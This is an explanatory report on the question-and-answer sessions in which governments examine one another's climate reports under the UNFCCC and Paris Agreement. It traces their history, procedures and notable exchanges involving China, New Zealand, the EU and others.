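# Question-and-answer sessions on national climate reports under the UNFCCC, and what an AI equivalent would add

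## What are these sessions, and why did governments create them?

Since 2014, governments that belong to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 climate treaty, have questioned one another in public about the climate reports they submit. China took its turn in Bonn on 13 June 2026. Its delegation's slides, *Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026), from China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment, put the country's 2021 greenhouse gas emissions at about 13 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 4.3% more than the year before. They also listed China's progress on five national targets. Other governments then asked questions. Canada, for example, asked what role remained for coal in China's energy mix.

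The meeting ran out of time for some of the replies, so China (2026) answered Canada in writing. It wrote that coal's share of primary energy had dropped from 72.4% two decades earlier to 53.2% in 2024, and that the main lesson was to build new supply before closing the old. This only partly answers the question, because coal's share can fall while the tonnage rises, and the reply gives no figure for how much coal China burns or expects to burn. Still, China explained its coal policy to Canada on the public record, whereas in 2009 it had objected to any international verification of its climate actions.

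The Bonn session was the third facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress (FMCP), the current form of these sessions. Each FMCP takes place during one of the twice-yearly meetings of the UNFCCC's Subsidiary Body for Implementation (SBI). The official aim, according to the UNFCCC's *Procedural summary report on the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress* (2026), is to promote transparency and accountability through an open exchange about what a country has done on its climate pledge and on climate finance. Thirty-seven countries presented in June 2026. Many, including China, sent officials from their environment ministries, while Australia sent its climate minister, Chris Bowen. Brazil's speaker was André Corrêa do Lago, who had presided over the 2025 climate summit. UN Climate Change's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports*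 (2026) quotes his argument that without transparency there can be "no credible way of assessing whether we are delivering".

### From report to question

The treaties call a state that has joined them a Party, and the European Union is a Party too. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each Party sets its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). A government can choose a weak target, and no other country has a say in how ambitious it is, but the government has to account for what it did about the target. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American think tank, points out that reporting and review are binding legal obligations under the agreement, though developing countries may claim some flexibility. C2ES (2025) calls building mutual trust the purpose of the whole system.

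The process starts with a biennial transparency report (BTR), which each Party submits every two years. The report covers the Party's emissions, its progress towards its NDC, and the finance and other support it has given or received. China submitted its first BTR at the end of 2024, along with its last report in the older format for developing countries (Xinhua, *China submits documents on tackling climate change to UN*, 2025).

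Independent experts then check the report in a stage called the technical expert review. Governments nominate the experts to a UNFCCC roster, and the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, coordinates each review. The UNFCCC's review of Australia's first BTR had a typical mix of eight experts from eight countries, including Mozambique, Nepal and Argentina, with a Belgian and a Chinese expert leading. Reviewers examine whether the report follows the common rules and consider how the Party is carrying out its pledge.

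In the last step, other governments ask questions, first in writing and then in the meeting room. These questions can cover matters that a check against reporting rules has little reason to examine. For example, China's NDC promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030, and the country had passed that figure by the end of 2024. Japan asked whether China would now raise the target. China replied that it had no plan to do so for 2030 and pointed to its new goal of 3,600 gigawatts by 2035. Both the question and the answer appear in the UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026), a compilation of the written exchanges. Nothing was wrong with China's reporting here; Japan was asking about a policy choice.

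The Paris Agreement also has a Global Stocktake, which reviews the world's collective progress every five years. Cogswell (2026), in *At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable*, contrasts it with the FMCP, in which one country at a time presents its policies and takes questions from its peers. Each government therefore faces questions about its own policies, which could go unnoticed in a global total.

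### The quarrel over "verification"

The 1992 treaty divided its Parties into two groups. Annex I lists, roughly, the countries that counted as developed at the time, and the rest are non-Annex I Parties. All Parties had to report, but developed countries had to report more than non-Annex I Parties, which included China and India. By 2007 China was overtaking the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide, and the division had become hard for the US government to accept.

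That December, governments met in Bali to plan the negotiation of a new agreement. The conference ran a day over, and near the end the head of the American delegation, Paula Dobriansky, objected and the hall booed her. Fox News (2015) reports that a South African delegate then called her intervention "most unwelcome", and that Kevin Conrad of Papua New Guinea told the Americans to get out of the way if they would not lead. The United States backed down. The conference then adopted a text, summarised in PreventionWeb's *Bali action plan*, that called on all Parties, including developing countries, to report on climate action that others could measure and verify, but did not specify who would verify it.

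Two years later, in Copenhagen, that gap led to a dispute that the Indian policy scholar Navroz Dubash described at the time as one of the conference's potential deal-breakers. *Performing accountability* (2021), a study of the later sessions for developing countries in the journal *Climate Policy*, draws on his account. The United States, under pressure from its domestic politics, insisted that developing countries "but particularly China" open their actions to international scrutiny. China and India objected that their climate actions were voluntary, and they did not want outsiders verifying them.

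Both positions are easy to understand. When pledges are voluntary, other countries have little to rely on except evidence that a country is carrying out its pledge, and a government that must persuade its own legislature to act will want that evidence from its largest competitor. On the other side, a country that volunteers to do something has not thereby agreed to be inspected. Having rich countries audit the efforts of poorer ones would also have reversed the 1992 bargain, under which the rich were to move first.

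Negotiators got past this impasse by changing the wording. Under the Copenhagen Accord, developing countries would report on their actions, with provision for "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that would ensure respect for national sovereignty. A government can take part in a consultation without conceding that others are entitled to check up on it. The United States, meanwhile, had got China to agree that foreigners would look at its reports and discuss them.

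Governments turned the phrase into a procedure with two tracks at Cancun in 2010. Developed countries would submit a biennial report, undergo a technical review by experts, and then answer other governments' questions in a multilateral assessment (MA). Developing countries would submit a biennial update report, undergo a technical analysis by experts, and then join other governments in a facilitative sharing of views (FSV). The two sessions looked much alike in the room. The political difference was in the wording, with "review" and "assessment" used for developed countries and "analysis" and "sharing of views" for developing ones.

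The rules for developed and developing countries also differed in substance. Developed countries had to report more and faced a stricter expert check. For developing countries, the UNFCCC's *International Consultation and Analysis* (2020) says the process must be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty", and the poorest countries and small island states could report when they chose. Even so, *Performing accountability* concludes that developing countries accepted more at Cancun than ever before. They had never before submitted their voluntary climate actions to any international scrutiny.

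Developed countries had their first session in December 2014, the same month developing countries began submitting their update reports. The first FSV took place in May 2016, after governments had already agreed to replace both kinds of session.

| Session | Who answers | Report under discussion | Expert check beforehand | First held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral assessment (MA) | Developed countries (Annex I) | Biennial report | Technical review | December 2014 |
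| Facilitative sharing of views (FSV) | Developing countries (non-Annex I) | Biennial update report | Technical analysis | May 2016 |
| Facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress (FMCP) | All Parties to the Paris Agreement | Biennial transparency report (BTR) | Technical expert review | June 2025 |

### One session for everyone

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement merged the two tracks into an enhanced transparency framework, in which every Party submits the same kind of report, undergoes the same kind of review and answers questions in the same session. The United States had wanted this common coverage in 2009. But the agreement also requires the process to be facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty, which is nearly the same formula that developing countries had secured for themselves at Cancun. *Performing accountability* rightly calls the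 resemblance striking. China and India gave up their separate track, and in exchange every Party came under that track's terms.

Countries then argued over how the detailed rules should treat differences between them. *Enhanced Transparency Framework in the Paris Agreement* (Prasad, Ganesan and Gupta, 2017), written for an Indian think tank, the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, describes their positions. Developed countries wanted one rulebook for everyone. India and China considered differentiation fundamental, and India thought the existing system needed only a few loopholes closed. The agreement already promised developing countries some flexibility, so a major question was who could claim it and on what grounds. China, Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay wanted each country to choose according to its own preferences and circumstances. The United States proposed a decision tree, a series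 of questions to determine whether a country qualified, and Australia wanted any country that used the flexibility to give its reasons.

Governments settled most of this at their 2018 conference in Katowice, though C2ES's *The Enhanced Transparency Framework (Discussion Paper)* notes that some technical details and reporting tables were left to later summits. The Paris rulebook is a single set of rules, with flexibility for developing countries that need it in light of their capacities. Under the rules, emissions data should be no more than two years old at submission, but China used the flexibility to submit three-year-old data in its first report. Japan asked which statistics were holding it back, and China answered that the country is vast and that its basic data follow different production cycles. Developing countries can still use the flexibility, but they may have to explain why in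 front of other governments.

The first FMCP took place in June 2025, almost eighteen years after the Bali conference. UN Climate Change's *Transparency under the Paris Agreement* (2025) reports that an initial group of countries had completed the full cycle of report, review and questions by the end of that year. The United States, which had pushed hardest for scrutiny of China, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and was not among the countries that questioned China in Bonn that June.

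The old dispute is not over. On 10 June 2026, the day the Bonn session opened, negotiators elsewhere at the same conference were discussing a UNFCCC website that lets users search the emissions data countries have reported. A planned feature would let users select several countries at once. The Arab Group, a bloc of Arab states, wanted a rule against that, although the data were already public. It said it could not accept any outcome that allowed comparisons among Parties, according to Bansard, Eni-ibukun and colleagues (2026), in *Bonn Highlights*. The European Union, Japan and others replied that governments had agreed on the feature a year earlier. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026) records that China supported the Arab Group. The talks on the website ended without agreement.

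### Answering without being penalised

Under the Paris Agreement, a country that falls short of its NDC has to explain itself, but it pays no fine and loses no rights. *Performing accountability* distinguishes answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others, from enforceability, the ability of others to impose a sanction when that conduct falls short. The study begins from a fuller definition by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who consider a government accountable only if others are entitled to hold it to standards, judge whether it has met them, and punish it if it has not.

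By that definition, the FMCP provides only weak accountability. Each country is held to a standard, its NDC, but it wrote that standard itself. Other governments can draw their own conclusions from the answers, but the session ends without a verdict or punishment. The country does explain itself in public, though whether that does any good by itself is disputed. The closest parallel is the Universal Periodic Review, in which members of the United Nations question one another on human rights. Some scholars of that process see ritualism in it, with states going through the motions of accountability, praising one another, and changing little. Others answer that governments strengthen a norm each time they publicly recommit to it, and that this, rather than shaming, was always the value of the process.

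Supporters of the climate sessions do not fully agree on their purpose. C2ES's *Harnessing the Opportunities of the Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2025) recommends the FMCP as a forum for sharing success stories and finding ways to cooperate. Cogswell puts more emphasis on accountability, and notes that in June 2026 several governments, including Britain's, had to say which policies would get them to their 2030 targets. The official mandate allows both purposes, but they can conflict, because a government that comes to show off its successes may not want to discuss a target it is about to miss.

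People who design international agreements on AI look at these sessions because an AI agreement may well start the same way, with voluntary pledges, no penalties for breaking them, and no pressure on states except questions from other governments. Governments have held the climate sessions in public since 2014, and the UNFCCC publishes recordings on its website.

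## How does a session work, and what may governments ask?

The rules for the FMCP fill eleven paragraphs in the annex to decision 18/CMA.1, the Katowice rulebook. The deadline for publishing the record is about four months after the written round opens.

### From the first question to the published record

A Party answers questions in a session as soon as possible after the expert reviewers publish their report on its BTR. If the reviewers have not finished within twelve months of the BTR's submission, the secretariat schedules the Party for the next available session anyway.

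Three months before the meeting, the secretariat opens an online portal for written questions. Any Party may ask, including one that is not due to answer questions itself. In *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement*, the SBI's chair, Julia Gardiner (2026), invited each government to nominate the officials who would use the portal. These officials choose a category from a list, such as the national inventory report (the Party's account of its emissions), then enter a title and the question. According to the UNFCCC's *FMCP Q&A Portal User Guide* (2026), they cannot change a question after saving it. A Party can edit its answers until the deadline, when the portal locks them, but other Parties can read each answer as soon as the Party saves it.

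Questions should arrive within the first month. The portal accepts later ones, but the Party may decide whether to answer questions submitted less than two months before the meeting. Answers are due one month before the meeting, or two weeks before for a developing country that needs the flexibility, but the Party only has to make its "best efforts" to meet the deadline. The secretariat publishes the questions and answers before the meeting so delegates can prepare follow-ups.

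At the meeting, each Party makes a presentation and then takes questions from any other Party. Decision 18/CMA.1 sets no time limits for this. For the fourth FMCP, in Antalya in November 2026, Gardiner kept the arrangements from Bonn that June. She asked each Party to record its full presentation in advance and to speak for no more than five minutes in the room. Parties go in sets of four or five, with about 90 minutes per set for statements and questions together, which leaves roughly 13 to 18 minutes of questions and answers per country. Gardiner advised governments to put detailed technical questions in writing and keep the meeting for policy, and encouraged them to ask no more than two questions at a time. A Party's experts may answer remotely.

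For 30 days after the meeting, a Party may choose to add written answers to questions asked there. The secretariat has a month to publish the record, which contains the questions and answers, the presentation, a recording of the meeting and a procedural summary.

The summary is procedural. The UNFCCC's summary for June 2026 lists the officials who spoke and the governments that asked questions, and notes that 42 questions remained when time ran out. It closes by congratulating all 37 Parties for "successfully undergoing FMCP". It contains no recommendations and no finding on whether any of them is on course to meet its NDC.

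### One question to New Zealand

In its first BTR, New Zealand committed to a pricing system for agricultural emissions by 2030. Its government dropped the plan in October 2025. The portal for the third FMCP opened on 8 March 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Third working group session of the Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress (FMCP3)* (2026), and questions were due by 8 April. On the last day, Australia posted a question about the pricing system as if the plan still stood. It cited the page of the BTR and asked for an update on New Zealand's related promise to help farmers measure their emissions by 2025 so that the pricing could work.

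New Zealand's answer was due on 8 May. It appears in the UNFCCC's *A compilation of questions to – and answers by – New Zealand* (2026), which the secretariat exported on 27 May, under the heading "No longer pricing agricultural emissions". New Zealand explained that it would rely on incentives from markets and industry and had committed more than NZ$400 million over four years to technologies that reduce farm emissions. It then answered Australia's question by saying that an online calculator for farmers had come out in October 2025, the same month the government abandoned the pricing system, and that officials had updated it in April 2026.

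Australia therefore learned something more important than what it had asked about. Someone who read only the BTR would still have believed that New Zealand was going to price farm emissions. New Zealand had already published the change in an amended emissions plan in January 2026, but its answer put the change on the UNFCCC's record alongside the BTR. The answer doesn't estimate how much higher emissions will be without the pricing. Because the rules provide no second written round, a government that wanted that figure would have had to ask for it during the session or post a late question that New Zealand was free to ignore.

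New Zealand's officials spoke on 12 June, in a group with Canada, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom. They mentioned that industry was phasing out coal for heating, and the Netherlands asked which policies would ensure this. New Zealand (2026) replied in writing that a regulation required industry to stop using coal for low- and medium-temperature heat by 2037. But it added that the government was writing a new planning law and did not expect to keep the regulation under it, though decisions were not final. It planned to rely on its emissions trading scheme, which makes companies pay for what they emit. The UNFCCC published New Zealand's reply on 25 June, within the 30 days, and the procedural summary followed on 2 July.

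### What governments may ask

An FMCP covers how the Party is implementing and achieving its NDC, and its efforts under Article 9 of the Paris Agreement, which deals with finance for developing countries. If a Party thinks a written question falls outside this scope, it may say so in its answer, and nobody has the power under the rules to overrule it. Neither New Zealand nor China called a question out of scope in the 2026 written round.

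Paragraph 149 of the UNFCCC rules bars expert reviewers from making political judgements and from reviewing the adequacy of a Party's NDC, its domestic actions or the support it provides. They also may not review a developing country's decision that it needs flexibility. The paragraphs on the FMCP contain no such list for governments, so they do not expressly forbid a government to ask whether an NDC is good enough. However, the FMCP's narrower scope covers carrying out an NDC and leaves out the choice of target, so a Party could reasonably call a question about a weak target out of scope.

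In practice, governments ask about subjects close to those the experts must avoid. When Japan asked China whether it would raise its wind and solar target, China answered without objecting that the question was out of scope. The experts also could not review whether China was really unable to supply the 2022 emissions data missing from its report, but the UNFCCC's compilation for China shows that the European Union asked what had prevented it. China gave the same general reasons that it gave Japan.

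The EU was more direct with New Zealand. It pointed out that New Zealand's projections put emissions above its 2030 target under existing measures, and asked what further policies it planned. New Zealand listed several, including more electric vehicle chargers and a scheme for refrigerants, and said it was exploring cooperation with other countries. It also disclosed that it had removed carbon capture from its projections, because the one project behind an expected saving of a million tonnes was no longer going ahead. New Zealand did not explain how it will close the gap to its target, but its reply gives other governments a good idea of how uncertain the target is. The best reason to let governments ask questions after the experts have finished is probably that they can ask whether a policy is adequate without anyone having to rule on it.

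### Who may ask

Only Parties may ask questions. Registered observers, such as environmental groups and research institutes, may watch from the room, and anyone can follow the meeting online. The UNFCCC's *Section H* (2018), a list of options negotiators considered in the spring of 2018, includes letting observers and other stakeholders take part alongside governments, but the final decision allows them only to observe.

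Observers already had the same complaint about the MA and the FSV. During the Katowice conference, *ECO*, the newsletter that the Climate Action Network's environmental groups publish at the negotiations, asked governments to let observers take part in the new session. ECO's *F. M. C. P* thanked the Marshall Islands for putting its questions to Germany, and said it would be more efficient to let observers ask directly. Observers still could not ask questions a year later, so ECO's *Multilateral Assessment* (2019) printed questions for the countries about to answer. It asked all of them, for example, what they had done to improve public access to information and public participation in climate policy.

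Campaigners can get a question asked only if a government is willing to ask it for them. They may know more about a country's domestic politics than foreign diplomats do, and they have no bilateral relationship to protect, so the rule probably prevents some of the harder questions from being asked. But states that had resisted being checked by other states would presumably have resisted questions from campaigners even more.

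English is the working language of the portal and the meeting, so a ministry that works in Spanish or Arabic has to answer technical questions in a foreign language by a deadline. Canada posted its June 2026 presentation in French as well as English.

### Countries that send no report

Paragraph 198 of the UNFCCC rules is meant to stop governments from avoiding questions by not reporting. If a Party has not submitted its BTR within twelve months of the due date, the secretariat arranges for it to take part in an FMCP at the next available opportunity. The first BTRs were due on 31 December 2024, so the twelve months ran out at the end of 2025. C2ES takes the paragraph to mean that no Party is exempt, and suggests that questions could be based on other documents, such as the national communications that countries also submit under the 1992 treaty.

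This rule is sensible but not strong. The secretariat has to make the arrangements "in consultation with the Party concerned", which gives a reluctant government some influence over the date, and the FMCP's rules contain no penalty for staying away. Other governments would also have less to ask about, because the best questions to New Zealand and China started from a particular page or figure in a BTR. Still, the negotiators had weaker options in 2018. One would have let each Party decide whether to take part, and another would have let it decide how often.

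The least developed countries and small island developing states have more freedom. They may submit BTRs at their discretion and go through the FMCP as a group. One of the 2018 options would have let them decide whether to go through it at all, but the final text omits it. Paragraph 198 makes no exception for them, but it depends on a due date they are free to disregard, so it is unclear how it fits with their discretion. C2ES reads the paragraph strictly. The Maldives and Mauritius, both small island states, presented individually in June 2026.

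### How the older sessions differed

Governments adopted the rules for the two earlier sessions in Durban in December 2011, in decision 2/CP.17 (UNFCCC, *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its seventeenth session*, 2012). A later decision, 20/CP.19, added rules for the experts who analysed developing countries' reports before an FSV. According to the UNFCCC secretariat's guide, these experts had to identify how much of the expected information a report contained, analyse that information, and work out what help the country needed to report better. They then finalised their summary in consultation with the country. The older sessions overlapped with the new one for a while. The UNFCCC (2025) scheduled the eighteenth FSV for June 2025, at the same conference as the first FMCP.

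| | MA | FSV | FMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is reviewed | Developed countries | Developing countries | All Parties to the Paris Agreement |
| On what | Emissions, progress towards the emission target, and the assumptions and methods behind it | The biennial update report and the experts' summary of it | Implementation and achievement of the NDC, and efforts on finance under Article 9 |
| Time for written answers | Two months | None set in decision 2/CP.17 | One month after questions close, or about six weeks with flexibility |
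| Time in the meeting | None set in decision 2/CP.17 | One to three hours for a Party or a group of up to five | None set in decision 18/CMA.1; about 90 minutes for four or five Parties in 2026 |
| Wording of the mandate | "Rigorous, robust and transparent", to promote comparability and build confidence | "Non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty" | Facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty |
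| Output | A record with the expert reviews, the questions and answers and an SBI summary; the SBI forwards conclusions to other bodies "as appropriate" | The experts' summary report and a record of the session | Questions and answers, presentation, recording and procedural summary |

When the UNFCCC launched the multilateral assessment (MA), the International Institute for Sustainable Development described it as a way for developed countries to compare their efforts (IISD, 2014). Comparison is difficult because two countries can both promise to cut emissions by 20% and mean different things, if one of them counts the carbon its forests absorb or buys credits for cuts made abroad. The rules therefore let governments ask about the assumptions and methods behind a target, as well as progress towards it.

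The FSV aimed only to make developing countries' actions and their effects more transparent, and the UNFCCC rules state that discussion of whether domestic policies are appropriate "is not part of the process". Under these rules, a government could ask a developing country how it had calculated the emissions saved by a solar programme, but not whether it should be building coal plants. The two kinds of question are hard to separate, however, because a request for information, such as "What are your plans for coal?", can also be an obvious criticism.

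The FMCP's rules include neither the MA's aim of comparison nor the FSV's bar on questioning whether policies are appropriate. Other governments may now ask developing countries about policies that the old rules protected. For developed countries, the main change is that the scope now includes the finance they provide to poorer countries. Experts reviewed this finance under the MA, but it was not on the list of subjects for governments to assess. In June 2026 Malawi asked New Zealand how its climate finance would meet the needs of vulnerable countries. New Zealand replied that it provided all of it as grants, and that more than 60% of the NZ$1.3 billion it had committed for 2022–2025 had gone to adaptation.

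The written round has also become shorter. For the MA of November 2024, governments had until 7 September to send questions and the countries being questioned had until 7 November to answer, according to the UNFCCC's *Third multilateral assessment (MA) working group session of the fifth cycle* (2024). The meeting began on 15 November, so answers could arrive as late as eight days before it. For an FMCP, officials usually have half as long to answer, and the delegates who will question them have about a month to read the answers.

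The MA could also have led to something stronger. The SBI was to forward conclusions to other UNFCCC bodies, and governments agreed in 2011 that revisions to the rules should take account of any future compliance regime for emission targets. The FMCP's rules have no equivalent.

Governments can compare countries themselves, even without a mandate to do so, by sending the same question to several Parties. On 8 April 2026 Canada asked New Zealand and China, in identical words, how they had used new technologies such as artificial intelligence to improve their emissions inventories. China replied that it had not yet used AI for this. New Zealand had tested AI for mapping land use and found that it detected small patches of forest that the usual methods missed. But it also reported so much forest where there was none that it could not be used without checks.

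## What happened when developed countries were questioned?

Developed countries answered questions in the multilateral assessment (MA) for ten years. The first session, in Lima on 6 and 8 December 2014, covered 17 Parties, and the last, in Baku on 15 and 16 November 2024, covered 14. Each cycle dealt with one set of biennial reports over several sessions. The second cycle began in November 2016 with 13 Parties, listed in the UNFCCC's *First working group session of the multilateral assessment under the second round*. The fifth covered 42 Parties in Dubai, Bonn and Baku, and the UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Implementation on its sixty-first session* (2025) describes Baku as the third session of the "fifth and final cycle". The Subsidiary Body's programme for June 2025, as the UNFCCC lists it, no longer included an MA.

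### Lima

Developing countries did most of the questioning in Lima. According to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Implementation on its forty-first session* (2015), 14 governments sent written questions, nine of them from developing countries. China and Egypt each wrote to 16 of the 17 Parties being questioned. In the room, China and Brazil each questioned 16 Parties. Twelve governments, including Burundi and Burkina Faso, wrote to the United States, while only China wrote to Latvia.

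China's main target was the European Union, which had promised to cut emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020. The EU had also offered a 30% cut if other developed countries made comparable commitments and the more advanced developing countries did enough. China called for more ambition and asked why the EU had attached those conditions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 December 2014* (2014). The Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth also highlighted the exchange.

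China's question was a good one because, by the EU's own figures, its emissions in 2013 were already 19% below 1990 levels and existing policies would bring them to 21% below by 2020, so the unconditional target required very little new action. The Bulletin doesn't give the EU's reply, and the SBI's report says only that the EU "provided further explanations" and refers readers to the webcast.

Later figures support China's point. The UNFCCC's *Summary reports on multilateral assessments at the fifty-ninth session* (2024), which covers the Dubai session of December 2023, shows that EU emissions were more than 20% below the 1990 level from 2014 onwards. The EU had therefore reached its 2020 target in the year China asked about it. In 2020, when the pandemic reduced economic activity, emissions were 32.1% below the 1990 level, more than the 30% cut that the EU had been unwilling to promise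 outright.

Switzerland had made a similar conditional offer, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2014* (2014) records its reply to China and Brazil. Switzerland said it was willing to raise its ambition but called for contributions from all Parties. Both the question and the answer look like part of the negotiation of the Paris Agreement, which governments were due to conclude a year later.

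South Africa and Fiji asked New Zealand whether its target, 5% below 1990 by 2020, was consistent with what climate scientists said was needed to keep warming under 2°C. New Zealand's climate ambassador, Jo Tyndall, answered that the target was in accordance with national circumstances. She gave a reason for having a modest target but didn't address the science.

The United States was aiming to cut emissions to about 17% below 2005 levels by 2020. South Africa asked whether that was consistent with the science, and Down To Earth reports that it also raised the choice of base year, since the other countries were counting from 1990. The American delegate, Richard Duke, answered about 2025 instead, pointing to a newly announced target of 26–28% below 2005 levels by that year, which he said would double the pace of decarbonisation. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records no follow-up to either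 exchange.

Governments were franker about their policies than about their targets. When asked about capturing carbon dioxide from power stations and storing it underground, the Netherlands said its pilot projects were late and the technology was not yet cutting emissions. Austria acknowledged that it needed additional measures, and Switzerland said its main policies would not be enough to meet its target. Luxembourg expected to have to buy carbon credits from abroad.

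The SBI's chair, Amena Yauvoli of Fiji, gave the conference a positive account. According to his speaking notes, the UNFCCC's *Procedural Notes for the Chair* (2014), developed countries were "on track to meet their 2020 targets", though some might need new measures. He didn't name those countries, even though Austria and Switzerland had just said this about themselves. The campaigners at ECO had hoped the session would deepen understanding of each country's situation, and they felt "a bit let down".

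### Who kept asking

The SBI's summaries name the governments that asked questions and list their topics, but they don't count the questions. A total per Party would have to come from each country's separate compilation of questions and answers, which would still leave out the questions asked aloud. The number of governments questioning each Party is the best measure of interest in the summaries. The table gives it for Lima, for nine of the 13 Parties in Dubai (including the EU, Britain and the United States), and for the Bonn session of June 2024, using the UNFCCC's *Summary reports on multilateral assessments at the sixtieth session*.

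| | Lima, 2014 | Dubai, 2023 | Bonn, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties counted | 17 | 9 of 13 | 15 |
| Governments that wrote | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Developing countries among them | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Average number writing to each Party | 6.0 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Governments that spoke | 17 | 15 | 19 |
| Average number speaking to each Party | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Interest in submitting written questions fell between Lima and Bonn, while interest in speaking rose. The mix of countries could explain part of this, because a large emitter attracts more questions than a small one. But among the seven Parties that appeared in both places (Austria, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Italy, New Zealand and Sweden), the average number of governments submitting written questions also fell, from 6.0 to 4.7, and the average number speaking rose from 3.9 to 6.9.

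The fall in written questioning was entirely among developing countries. Only Australia, Britain, the EU, Japan, New Zealand and the United States submitted written questions in Bonn, and they mostly sent them to every EU member state on the list. Developing countries still took about 60% of the turns in the room, as they had in Lima. The summaries give no reason for the change. Workload may be the reason, since written questions were due months ahead and many of the same ministries had their own first biennial transparency reports to finish by the end of 2024.

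The change matters because written answers stay on the UNFCCC's website as text, while spoken ones usually survive only in the recording. Slovenia's and Spain's sessions in Dubai have no recording because of technical problems. Denmark later supplied some of its Bonn answers in writing.

Spoken exchanges were also short. Questions and answers averaged 16 minutes per Party, according to the start and end times the UNFCCC gives for the Bonn recordings. Malta's session took under five minutes, and New Zealand's took 32. On average, each government asking questions had about three minutes, including the reply.

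### What they asked

Most questions were about policy. All 15 Parties in Bonn answered questions about their policies, but the summaries list questions about targets for only seven. Only Denmark answered a question about the climate finance it gave to developing countries, a subject outside the MA's official scope. The examples below, mostly from Lima, show the range of questions.

| Subject | Question | Answer on record |
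|---|---|---|
| Method | China asked Cyprus why its chart showed emissions dropping sharply around 2012, when its inventory put them 52% above 1990 | "Further explanations", on the webcast only |
| Method | South Africa asked the EU about counting land use and forests towards its target | Doing so would add a further 2% reduction |
| Policy | Brazil asked Spain why it had decided to tax fluorinated gases | These emissions were on course to double, and existing law could not hold them down |
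| Policy | The United States asked Italy about having the most cars per person in the world | Newer vehicles and infrastructure, a shift to other transport, and cleaner fuels |
| Meeting the target | Brazil asked Croatia about a projected rise in emissions | EU rules allowed a rise of 11% outside the carbon market, and Croatia was trying to stay below that |
| Finance | A government asked Denmark, in Bonn, about its climate finance for developing countries | On the recording only |

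China compared two of Cyprus's own figures and asked for an explanation, as an expert reviewer might. Brazil's question to Croatia was useful in a different way, because everyone present learned from the answer that an EU member could let some of its emissions grow and still comply with the rules.

The later questions sound more like requests for advice. In Bonn, governments asked France how the public had reacted to its ban on some short domestic flights, and asked Germany what it had learned from electrifying its railways. In Dubai, someone asked Britain how it had benefited from having its reports reviewed. Officials may well find such answers useful at home, but governments can give them without discomfort.

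Timing probably explains much of this. The MA's task was to assess progress towards 2020 targets, and by the fifth cycle 2020 was over. All 15 Parties in Bonn reported that they had met their targets. Governments could and did ask about 2030, but assessing progress towards 2030 targets was not part of the MA's task.

### When a target was weak

New Zealand faced the toughest questioning of any Party in Bonn. Twelve governments questioned it, including South Africa, which had challenged New Zealand's target in Lima, and two Pacific island states, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu. New Zealand reported that it had achieved its 5% cut. It met the target with the help of forestry and carbon credits, although its emissions before counting forests had risen by 19.5% since 1990.

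Governments asked New Zealand how it had met the 2020 target and what that meant for its later targets on methane, much of which comes from its cattle and sheep. They also asked about its intention to expand oil and gas production and its plans to put a price on farm emissions. According to the UNFCCC, New Zealand responded to every question, but the summary doesn't include the responses. It lists the farm pricing plan, which the government abandoned in 2025, among New Zealand's commitments.

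New Zealand is the clearest case of persistence across the three sessions because South Africa came back to the subject, though it took almost ten years. Spain's case shows how easily a subject could be dropped. In Lima, China asked why Spain expected higher emissions by 2020 from the sectors outside the EU's carbon market, such as transport and buildings. Spain replied that a new plan, Roadmap 2020, should put it on track to meet its national target of cutting those sectors' emissions by 10% from 2005 levels.

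When Spain returned in December 2023, it reported that it had met its 2020 commitment "through its contribution to achieving the joint EU target". The summary doesn't state whether Spain reached its own 10% target, and it attributes the large drop in Spanish emissions in 2020 mainly to the pandemic. The UNFCCC lists questions about energy storage, organic farming, a carbon footprint registry and a citizens' assembly, but none about Roadmap 2020. China did not question Spain this time, and of the four governments that had questioned it aloud in Lima, only New Zealand spoke again.

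The same wording covers Ireland, whose national target was a 20% cut from 2005 levels in the sectors outside the carbon market. Its total emissions, excluding land use, were 6.1% higher in 2020 than in 1990. Because the EU as a whole had met its target, Ireland could report success without saying how it had done against its national target. The recorded questions were about future years.

Russia faced even less questioning. It had promised to cut emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by 2020, and in 2020 they were 35.1% below, partly because of the restructuring of its economy. Its 2030 target is 30% below 1990, so Russia could let its emissions rise for a decade and still meet it, which makes it an obvious country to press. In 2024, no government sent Russia a written question, and no developed country spoke at its session. Brazil, South Africa and Sudan asked about data for farming and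 forests, solid waste, and lessons from an earlier climate policy.

Russia received no written questions, probably because Western governments were reluctant to hold a friendly public exchange with it after its invasion of Ukraine. Belarus, Russia's ally, received none either. A session that relies on volunteers to ask questions cannot ensure that the weakest targets get the most attention.

### Could anyone compare the answers?

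Governments had wanted the MA to make developed countries' efforts comparable. The SBI's summaries from Dubai and Bonn show how hard that was.

| Party | Target for 2020 | Change in emissions, 1990–2020, without land use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% below 1990 | −32.1% | Met |
| United States | About 17% below 2005 | −7.1% | Met |
| New Zealand | 5% below 1990 | +19.5% | Met, with forestry and carbon credits |
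| Russia | 25% below 1990 | −35.1% | Met |
| Cyprus | A share of the EU's target | +52.6% | Met, through the EU's joint result |

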